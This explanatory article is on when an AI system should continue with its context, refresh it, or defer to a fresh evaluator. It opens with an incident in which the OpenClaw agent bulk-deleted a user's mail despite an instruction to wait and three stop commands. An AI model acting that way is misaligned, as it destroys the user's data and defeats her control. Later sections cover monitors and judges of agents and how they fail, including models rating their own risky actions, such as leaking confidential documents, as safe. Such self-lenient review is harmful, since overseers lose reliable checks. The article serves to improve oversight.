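# When to refresh an AI's context or send a high-stakes decision to a fresh evaluator

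## The choice between continuing, refreshing and fresh judgment

An AI system working through a long task must repeatedly decide whether an action or a piece of output is acceptable. The quality of those decisions depends on the model and on its context, which is everything the model can read when it answers: instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier text. As the task goes on, the context grows, and it can lose information or bias the model's judgment. Anyone relying on such a system needs a rule for when it can keep deciding with its current context, when that context should be refreshed first, and when the decision should go to a fresh evaluator.

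A well-documented failure of this kind happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on a Mac mini. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (her post, quoted in Willison, 2026). The workflow had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue said that her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent started trashing mail in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing and then told it to stop in three different wordings, but it continued until she ran to the computer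 and killed the processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its reply, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was not entirely sure of it. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but in remarks quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she might have missed something. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is poor evidence that the rule was still in its context when the deleting began, because Yue had just restated the rule in her question. Controlled experiments on instructions lost in compaction, discussed under refreshing the context, are a better guide to the mechanism than this one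 case.

### The basic terms

An evaluator is the model, program or person that decides whether an action or output is acceptable. In Yue's setup, the agent that proposed the deletions was also the evaluator that let them through. It judged them with the context it had built up over the whole job, which makes it a continuing evaluator.

Most of what the agent did that evening, such as searching and listing Yue's mail, was harmless. But the moment before the first bulk deletion was a high-stakes state, meaning a point in a task where a wrong decision would cause large or hard-to-reverse harm.

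Refreshing means repairing or rebuilding the context from trusted records and then letting the same evaluator decide. Yue's original message was such a record, and a program could have restored it word for word after the compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that rules in the OpenClaw agent's MEMORY.md file survive compaction. The agent wrote Yue's rule there, but only after the damage was done.

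A fresh evaluator sees none of the working context, only the handoff packet it is given for the decision. Some commenters on Yue's post proposed a version of this, a second OpenClaw to watch the first. Whether it would have helped depends on the packet. If the second model had received Yue's instruction and the proposed command, it could easily have seen that they conflicted. If the packet had been based on the compacted summary, the model would have seen a request to tidy an inbox and a command that tidies it, and would probably have approved.

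An evaluator can err by approving a bad action (a miss) or rejecting a good one (a false refusal). Context reliability is how much trust an evaluator's judgments deserve given its present context, and it is measured by the error rate. A fresh evaluator may still have a high error rate, so it counts as a qualified evaluator only after someone has measured its errors on cases like those it will judge.

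### An agent checking itself and a separate judge

In the Yue case, an agent judges its own action. Many systems instead use a separate model to judge other models' work, and it may review hundreds of items in one long conversation. Both kinds of judgment can degrade, for partly different reasons.

An agent reviewing itself has its earlier work in its context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated actions as safer and more correct when they took those actions to be their own. The effect was large when the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation, where an agent's proposed action normally appears, but very small when the model was only told that it was the author. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also identifies context length as a problem. A session that produces work routinely accumulates more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models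 read text), while a reviewer given only the finished piece typically reads 5,000 or fewer.

A separate judge isn't evaluating its own work, but its earlier verdicts can bias later ones. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged the same items in a clean conversation and after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The history moved the probability of a "no" by roughly five percentage points on average, with about twice the effect on items where the model was unsure to begin with. A five-point shift matters little for a single spam-filter verdict, but it is more worrying for a close call about a dangerous action.

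Clearing old verdicts should be enough for the judge, and *AMEL* recommends a clean context for each item. For the agent, however, a refresh can restore a lost instruction but still leave the proposed action in the agent's own turn, so it may well continue to judge itself leniently.

### Four routes and two questions

At any decision, the system can continue with its current evaluator, refresh the context and ask the same evaluator, send the decision to a fresh evaluator, or send it to a person. The choice depends on how bad an error would be and how much trust the current context deserves.

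| | Context reliable | Context doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Continue | Refresh, then let the same evaluator decide |
| **High stakes** | Continue if a separate judge decides; use a qualified fresh evaluator if the agent would be judging its own action | Qualified fresh evaluator; a person if none is qualified or the harm would be irreversible |

These are defaults. Published experiments bear on the separate cells, and none has tested the table as a complete policy.

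The choice between continuing, refreshing and fresh judgment does not extend to approvals that a user has reserved, as Yue did. Those decisions belong to the user, however reliable the evaluator may be. A fresh evaluator could have noticed that Yue's approval was missing, but only Yue could have given it.

Her test inbox was in the top left cell. It held few emails and little could be lost, so continuing was reasonable. Moving to the real inbox raised the stakes, and that inbox was large enough to trigger the compaction, so the job went from the top left cell to the bottom right in one step. This is probably common, because long jobs on real data tend to be the ones where errors do serious harm and the context is strained. Weeks of good behaviour in a small trial therefore give little evidence of how the AI will behave in the bottom right cell.

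Practitioners already sort work in a similar way. Breeanna Whitehead, an AI operations consultant whom Goldman interviewed, designs handoff points so that some tasks go fully to the agent, some get a quick review and some stay with people. The table sorts individual decisions within a task, because the same task can include many harmless searches and a command that could do severe damage.

Using a fresh evaluator for everything adds cost and delay, and it can make results worse when the evaluator lacks relevant context. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system repeatedly revised its output on the advice of a judge that had not seen the material the output had to respect. The system ended up worse than it began on two of three collections of tasks, and on instruction following, the judge's reports led to worse results than no report at all. Using a more capable judge did not make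 up for the missing material.

### Where the idea comes from

According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the question of when a machine should decline to decide dates back to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow worked on pattern recognition, where a classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, and he added the option of giving no answer. The machine sets those cases aside, typically for a person to handle.

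Chow's rule for choosing them is short. For an input *x*, the classifier estimates the probability of each class and takes the highest. It rejects the input if

max P(class | *x*) < *T*,

where *T* is a threshold between 0 and 1. With *T* at 0.9, the classifier answers when its best guess has a 97% chance of being right and passes when the chance is 60%. The highest class probability is also the probability that the answer will be correct, so the rule sets aside the inputs most likely to end in error. Raising *T* buys fewer errors with more rejections, a tradeoff that Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

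Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, sometimes no value of the threshold *T* gives the best choice of what to reject. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which helps if the errors in each class tend in a known direction. It is less clear what would help an evaluator whose confidence and verdict come from the same damaged context.

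*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two standard reasons for a model to reject an input. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot work out the right answer from what it sees, and the other is novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Yue's case fits neither well, because deleting old mail is familiar work and, with the instruction gone, nothing about it looked ambiguous. The nearest match is ambiguity caused by a relevant feature missing from the input. But a classifier trained without that feature can at least learn to be unsure, while an agent that had the instruction and then lost it gets no such warning that something is missing.

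Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the receiver of a rejected case is at deciding it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) added the receiver's error to the calculation and called the result learning to defer. Ordinary rejection learning gives the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, while learning to defer sets the penalty to the next decision-maker's error on that case. They proved that the two approaches coincide when the receiver's loss is the same on every case, for instance when it is never wrong. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind. It should pass those cases to a doctor unless the doctor is even worse at them, in which case the model should answer even though it is unsure.

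Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach its usual form, which pairs a classifier with a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The ideal rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that input. The requirement for a qualified evaluator comes from this line of work, because we can't tell whether handing over a decision helps without knowing the evaluator's error rates.

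*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals. The models then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate to a human. Some tended to act even when they were right only a little more than half the time, while others escalated at over 90% accuracy, and two models from the same family could differ by 38 percentage points. About two thirds of the model-condition combinations showed overconfidence. Each decision took place in a fresh two-turn conversation, so the models were this inconsistent even without a long context.

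### Reliability that depends on the context

The same AI model can evaluate the same case reliably in one context and unreliably in another. Most of this older work does not account for such changes, because it treats each decision-maker's skill on a given kind of case as fixed. In that work, skill may differ between melanoma types but not between morning and afternoon.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track a changing state, with an exact answer to check at every turn. Accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the models kept the full history, but held up when a summary of the current state, verified by a solver program, replaced it. Besides the length of a conversation, what other participants say can affect judgment. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated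 an identical answer differently depending on the simulated discussion around it, and the direction of the shift varied by judge.

The closest precedent is research on human experts whose accuracy changes as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls with every further case they are handed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, dropped from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system estimates an expert's current performance from their recent right and wrong answers. In tests with simulated experts, it beat deferral methods that don't account for time.

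For an AI, the chance of a correct judgment also depends on context. Let p(*x*, *c*) be the chance that a model judges case *x* correctly in context *c*. Continuing leaves that chance unchanged. Refreshing keeps the model but replaces *c* with a rebuilt context *c′*, so the chance becomes p(*x*, *c′*). A fresh evaluator has its own chance of being right, q(*x*, *h*), where *h* is the handoff packet, and it is the most accurate choice when q(*x*, *h*) exceeds both p(*x*, *c*) and p(*x*, *c′*). How much a difference in accuracy is worth depends on the stakes and prices.

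A model differs from a tired radiologist in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues assume that their expert recovers overnight and hardly at all within a session, which is reasonable for people, but a program can rebuild a model's context in the middle of a task. That is why refreshing is one of the routes here and has no counterpart in learning to defer. Second, fatigue mostly builds up over many cases, so a record of recent answers gives some warning of it, whereas compaction can remove an instruction in a single step. A monitor that judged Yue's agent by its recent record would have rated it highly just before it began deleting emails, because it had worked well in the test inbox for weeks.

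## How a context makes an evaluator less reliable

By Yue's account, her agent went wrong because its context no longer contained an instruction it needed. An evaluator can also have every fact it needs and still judge badly because something else in the context biases it. Restoring the missing information fixes the first problem, but the second requires removing the score or verdict that causes the bias. A program that clears the context to do this may also delete a needed instruction.

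A fact buried in the context is effectively missing if the model doesn't use it, because its verdict is the same as it would be without the fact.

### Missing information

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer support desk, took correct runs by an agent and inserted one faulty step into each. Four types of fault changed what the agent did but not its final reply. A judge model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault.

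The judge flagged 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged their clean originals just as often because the text it read was exactly the same for both. Mohammadi recommends reporting the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals, and for these four types of fault the difference was zero. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

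A more capable judge would have done no better with only the request and the reply, because nothing in them distinguished good runs from bad ones. An agent that has lost an instruction in compaction similarly lacks the information it needs to judge its work, so asking how confident it is will reveal little.

### Context rot in 2025 and now

Models often get worse at using information as the input around it grows. This is called context rot, after *Context Rot* (2025) by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

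The tests extended an older one called needle in a haystack, in which a tester puts a known sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. Models scored almost perfectly on the standard version, but its questions share words with the needle, so a model can succeed by matching those words. Chroma wrote needles that resembled the question to varying degrees. It then kept each question and needle the same while varying the amount of surrounding text, using eight lengths and eleven needle positions.

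Performance fell as the text got longer in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle and the question were less similar. In short texts, the better models answered correctly even when the two were dissimilar, so the questions were not too difficult. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences close to the answer but wrong. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. That difference matters a lot for an evaluator, because a system can send an abstention to someone else, but a confident approval gives no reason to stop.

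These results are now out of date for plain retrieval. A harder successor test, MRCR v2, fills a long conversation with similar requests and asks for the response to a particular one. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-needle version at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000, compared with 73.8% and 91.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the ongoing problems with long contexts.

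That seems right for finding a passage, but less so for tasks that require combining many passages. In GraphWalks, a model gets a long list of links between nodes and has to search the network outward from a starting point. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5's score on this task fell from 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But as Chroma pointed out, a longer input in this benchmark also means a larger network, which is a harder problem at any length. On the benchmark's "Parents" questions, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

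*LEAPS* (2026) compared three abilities as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady, while state tracking (keeping up with something that changes) declined smoothly. Learning a pattern from examples improved at first, because strong models could use the extra examples, and then declined. In the largest drops, a model lost 80% of its score at the shortest length.

Harder questions can also lower a model's scores when the context length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but every model's scores fell sharply as the questions became harder.

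An evaluator's work is usually closer to state tracking than to recall. Before approving a deletion, the evaluator has to know which permissions the user gave, which the user later withdrew, and what the agent has done since. A near-perfect retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge well late in a long task.

### Length and conflicting content

A longer context also contains more material that the model might confuse with what it needs. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of this material in five small open models. Each test contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the context length and the statement's position fixed and changed the surrounding text.

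Accuracy hardly changed when the filler was neutral, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form about various nouns, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code, not from those that merely had the same format. In the shorter tests, all five models were right at least 97% of the time when no statement gave the river a different code, and between 25% and 52% of the time when one or more did.

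Liu's explanation rests on attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σ exp(s_j)),

where s\* is the evidence's score and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and a thousand unrelated tokens each score 0. The evidence keeps about 96% of the attention. Add one near-copy that also scores 10, and the share drops to 49%. So one rival can cost far more than a thousand irrelevant tokens.

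Measurements inside the models fit this account. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a\* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in the probability the models gave the right answer, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If larger evaluators behave similarly, conflicts could build up in a context without visible harm until verdicts suddenly get worse.

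Part of the loss in the conflict result is unavoidable, though, and is weak evidence about attention. Nothing in the task as Liu describes it marks one code as the right one, so if a context gives the river two codes, even a perfect reader can only guess. The neutral-filler result doesn't have this problem, but it covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters on one artificial task. The kind of padding also matters. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than two points.

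Despite these objections, two versions of an instruction, or an old value next to a new one, are probably a bigger problem for a working agent than a thousand lines of irrelevant tool output. Shortening the context helps only if it removes the outdated version, and it does harm if it removes the current one.

Performance can also fall late in a task for reasons unrelated to the context. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave coding agents repairs that depended on one another in chains of increasing depth. Most of the growth in context length occurred by depth four, but scores kept falling at greater depths. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths. Refreshing the context can't help much when an agent is failing because the work has become harder.

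### Judges that read long records

Several benchmarks test evaluators on records of what an agent did. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge every step in such a record and to find the first error. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower for individual steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points lower for finding the first error. The longest records may well come from the hardest tasks, so context length may not explain the whole drop.

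Models overlooked small factual errors and rule violations in long texts, which leads to misses. They also imagined constraints that weren't in the rules and marked correct steps as wrong, which leads to false refusals. Gemini's accuracy dropped substantially on long records when it didn't use extended reasoning, but stayed relatively stable when it did.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had evaluators choose the better of two records. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for language models that read both records at once, probably because they had twice as much text to read, and more gradually for models that scored each record separately.

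Two of the errors in that benchmark resemble the inbox case. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often rewarded an agent for carrying out the original plan. The later request replaced the earlier one, so the right answer was available, unlike in Liu's river task. Judges also often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a record if many harmless and helpful turns came before it. The benchmark doesn't show whether they missed the violation because the record was long or were biased towards leniency by the earlier good behaviour.

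*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks and found that accuracy depended both on selecting the right evidence and on working out what it meant for the user's request. A judge could correctly establish that the requested file existed and still overlook an action that made the run unacceptable. Models that monitor agents for safety also miss more in very long transcripts, though reminders partly offset this.

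### Rating one's own action

In the experiments so far, the evaluator lacked or overlooked something. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested a case where the evaluator had the whole action in front of it and only the action's place in the conversation changed. The test of code correctness worked as follows:

1. A model received a reported software problem and the relevant files, and wrote a patch.
2. The researchers ran the project's own tests on the patch to establish whether it worked.
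3. The model rated the patch out of ten in a new context, where the patch appeared in the user's message with no sign of who wrote it.
4. The model rated the same patch again, but this time the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up.

In another version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. The patch was the same in every version, so better code could not explain a higher rating in the later ones.

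The paper counts ten models, although its list has eleven names: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5. All showed the bias in at least some settings. There were four main datasets:

- **Code correctness:** patches for real software problems, with tests to show which ones worked.
- **Code risk:** patches in which the model had followed misleading comments in the files and written insecure code.
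- **Harmful computer use:** 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. The rating model had not produced the actions itself.
- **Email agents:** a simulation in which a model handled company email and could leak confidential documents.

The clearest measure comes from code correctness, where tests showed which patches worked. Here, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, but fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same response. Out of every hundred pairs of a working and a broken patch, the model therefore misranked about one in the new context,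 but eight or eleven when judging the code as its own.

The fall happened because the models' ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together. A stricter threshold would not fully fix this, because it would also reject more working patches.

In one code-risk setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at nine or ten out of ten in a new context, but at zero when the disclosure was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

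When the patch stayed in the user's message, changing the stated author from the model itself to another model, or naming no author, typically changed average ratings by no more than half a point out of ten. Adding a line that claims somebody else did the work won't remove the bias if the action is still in the model's own turn.

The researchers also varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and the bias neither shrank nor grew consistently with more reasoning. It sometimes weakened, possibly because longer reasoning separated the model from its earlier output.

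The bias is easy to miss in testing. When models rated other models' code in the same self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on a fixed set of examples could therefore conclude that its judgment is excellent, then deploy it and have it do noticeably worse at judging its own work. The prepared computer-use scenarios were an exception, with meaningful shifts even though the rating model had not generated the actions.

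These short, simple experiments did not include long multi-turn tasks or compaction, so the size of the bias late in a real job is unknown. Encouragingly, the judge in the new context was often the same model that had written the code. At least on this task, moving the action into a fresh context was enough to restore the model's judgment, without a more capable evaluator.

### Earlier verdicts and scores

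In *AMEL*, runs of 5 to 50 earlier verdicts biased judges, and 50 had no more effect than 5. It also didn't matter whether five skewed verdicts came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout. A short context can therefore still bias a judge, and trimming a conversation to its last few verdicts probably wouldn't remove the bias.

Histories of "no" influenced models about one and a half times as strongly as histories of "yes", and even a balanced history moved models slightly toward "no". In a safety review this would mean more false refusals than misses, which is less dangerous but still a problem. The average effect is fairly uncertain because about 7% of replies weren't a clear yes or no. On the least favourable assumption about those replies, the effect shrinks to roughly a seventh of its size.

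An earlier score for the item under review can do more damage. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) builds on research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the study, eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality.

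Each judge saw a text in three conditions. In the first it had only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, a note said that the text was a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The earlier score carried no information about the text, so an independent judge would have ignored it. This is how the third condition compared with the first:

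| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The last two changes in acceptance are within the margin of error. Susceptibility didn't follow size or general ability, since two commercial models shifted most and a 70-billion-parameter open model barely shifted. A team therefore can't assume that a model with high overall quality will be unaffected by an earlier score.

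On one creative-writing text, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 assigned a 93% probability to a score of 5 without the note. With the note, it assigned nearly all the probability to a 4, and the result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For this text, the presence of a failing score seems to have mattered more than its value. But the design can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

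A similar effect appeared in real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content, with human labels as the correct answers. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. In 219 other cases, a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. This is worrying for any second check that receives the first checker's verdict, because the second check is meant to catch the first one's errors.

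Telling the evaluator to ignore the earlier verdict does not reliably fix this. In the campaign data, such a warning reduced the average loss of accuracy to zero, but seven of 163 correct answers still changed to the false label. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same warning did not help, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Removing the earlier verdict is simpler and more dependable. A competent reviewer's score, unlike the random ones used here, carries information that would be lost, but that loss is usually worth accepting if the aim is an independent second opinion.

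### Past cases and approval decisions

Some systems look up how they handled similar past requests and add those cases to the context. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied how this affects close calls. Their main experiment used 65 invented requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a quarter to three quarters of the time without past cases in its context.

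In one request, a customer wanted a refund after an update removed the advertised online mode from a game they had bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. When shown three similar cases marked "deny", DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts. When the researchers changed only those three marks to "approve", it approved the refund in all six.

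To separate the recorded decisions from the facts, Yao and colleagues wrote two sets of near-copies for every request. The facts of one set called for approval under the policy and those of the other for denial. They then showed each set with "approve" on every case, with "deny" on every case, or with no decisions at all. DeepSeek approved the 65 requests at these rates:

| Decision shown on the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
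|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Down the columns, changing "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average. On the same requests, approval rose 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of invented policies, it rose 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 each for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases carried no decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often after seeing facts that called for approval than after seeing facts that called for denial. This may be because a request looks weaker next to cases that clearly meet the rules. The effect did not simply move DeepSeek toward the right answer. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about the same size on those they would have approved as on those they would have denied.

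The two effects make past cases hard to use safely. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. Adding three past cases correctly marked "approve" lowered the rate to 44.1%, although someone who added them would probably expect it to rise.

Recorded decisions influence an evaluator much more when the past cases closely resemble the current request. When the past cases were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 43 points to 9. With those same cases, it was 4 points on requests outside the selected close calls. An agent that retrieves loosely related history is at less risk than one that retrieves almost identical actions, but good retrieval systems are designed to find close matches.

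Past cases can also help. On 24 simple cases with a calculable answer, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases and 93.8% of the time with three correctly marked ones. With wrongly marked cases it was right 81.2% of the time, though the test was too small to establish the difference between correct and wrong marks. Deleting all history to avoid bias may discard useful guidance, so checking it first can be better. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before showing it. With a quarter of the stored decisions wrong at random, this cut the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal, partly because the checking model also made errors.

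On the invented policies, thinking before answering reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek from 55 points to 38, which is still large. Together with the weak results of reasoning on self-attribution and anchoring, this suggests that longer deliberation does not reliably correct bias. It may help more with buried information, as it did for Gemini on long records.

### Telling the faults apart

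Either kind of fault can produce the same wrong verdict, as with the judges that excused a violation after a long run of good behaviour. A controlled change to the context can often show which fault caused it. If the verdict becomes correct when the needed fact is placed right next to the question, the fact was probably missing or buried. If it becomes correct when neutral text of the same length replaces the earlier turns, the error came from the content of those turns rather than their length. These tests work best on recorded decisions whose right answer is known, and each needs to be repeated several times because models vary between attempts.

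| Fault | Symptom | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Needed information is missing | The evaluator flags good and bad cases equally often | Restore the information from a trusted record |
| A long record buries the needed information | The evaluator overlooks a single bad step or finds the first error too late | Check the record step by step, or put the relevant parts beside the question |
| Old and new instructions or values conflict | The verdict fits an outdated request | Remove the outdated version or mark the current one |
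| The action is in the evaluator's own earlier turn | Bad actions get better ratings than they do in a new context | Move the action to a fresh context |
| The conversation holds many earlier verdicts | Close calls drift toward the usual verdict | Judge each item in a clean context |
| An earlier score or label for the same item is visible | The new verdict stays close to the old one, or a good item narrowly fails | Remove the earlier score or label |
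| Similar past cases are in the context | Close calls change when only the recorded decisions change | Check the recorded decisions, and test whether the cases improve accuracy |

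## Deciding which actions are high-stakes

A lost instruction or a biased rating matters most in a high-stakes state, so something has to recognise that state before the action runs.

Four tests cover most cases. The examples in the table follow rules that Anthropic wrote for Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Test | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Editing a file under version control | Overwriting a project's shared history |
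| How much does it affect? | Deleting one named file | Deleting everything that matches a pattern |
| Who else does it affect? | Cancelling a job the agent started | Cancelling other people's jobs on a shared cluster |
| Did the user authorise this exact action? | The user named the action | The user made a general request that might include it |

The first two tests work together. Permanently deleting a scratch file is irreversible, but nobody needs the file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 10 that reflects this. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Leaks score high partly because a backup can restore a deleted table but can't retrieve a password that has left the machine.

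Anthropic graded authorisation on a separate scale. Consent doesn't reduce the effect of a deletion, but it makes going ahead less likely to be a mistake. The consent has to cover the specific action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, while asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had only agreed to cancel their own job, and the one the agent picked might have belonged to someone else.

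The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on when it runs. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so the risk depends on whether there are any. Claude Code therefore checks for uncommitted work itself before such a command runs and passes the result to the model reviewing it. It also checks whether a push would go to a public or private repository. These facts come from the current state of the machine, so a faulty context can't distort them.

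### Fixed rules outside the conversation

If an agent applies the four tests itself, a faulty context would affect both its decision and its judgment of whether the decision needs care. After a compaction like the one Yue described, a bulk deletion looks like an ordinary step in tidying an inbox. A rule enforced by a program doesn't depend on what is still in the agent's context. If Yue's setup had required her approval for every bulk deletion, the program would have stopped and asked her, even though her instruction was no longer in the agent's context.

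Claude Code lets users set limits in the conversation or in a settings file. If a user writes "don't push until I review" in the conversation, the reviewing model will treat that as a reason to block a push. However, the model finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, so Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. Rules in a settings file persist. An "ask" rule always brings up a prompt for a matching command, and a "deny" rule always blocks it. Claude Code applies both before it consults any model.

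Rules like these also have to be hard for the agent, or anything the agent reads, to change. Claude Code ignores reviewer settings stored in a project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. In auto mode, it also requires a review of most changes to its own configuration folder, even if a user's rule would allow them.

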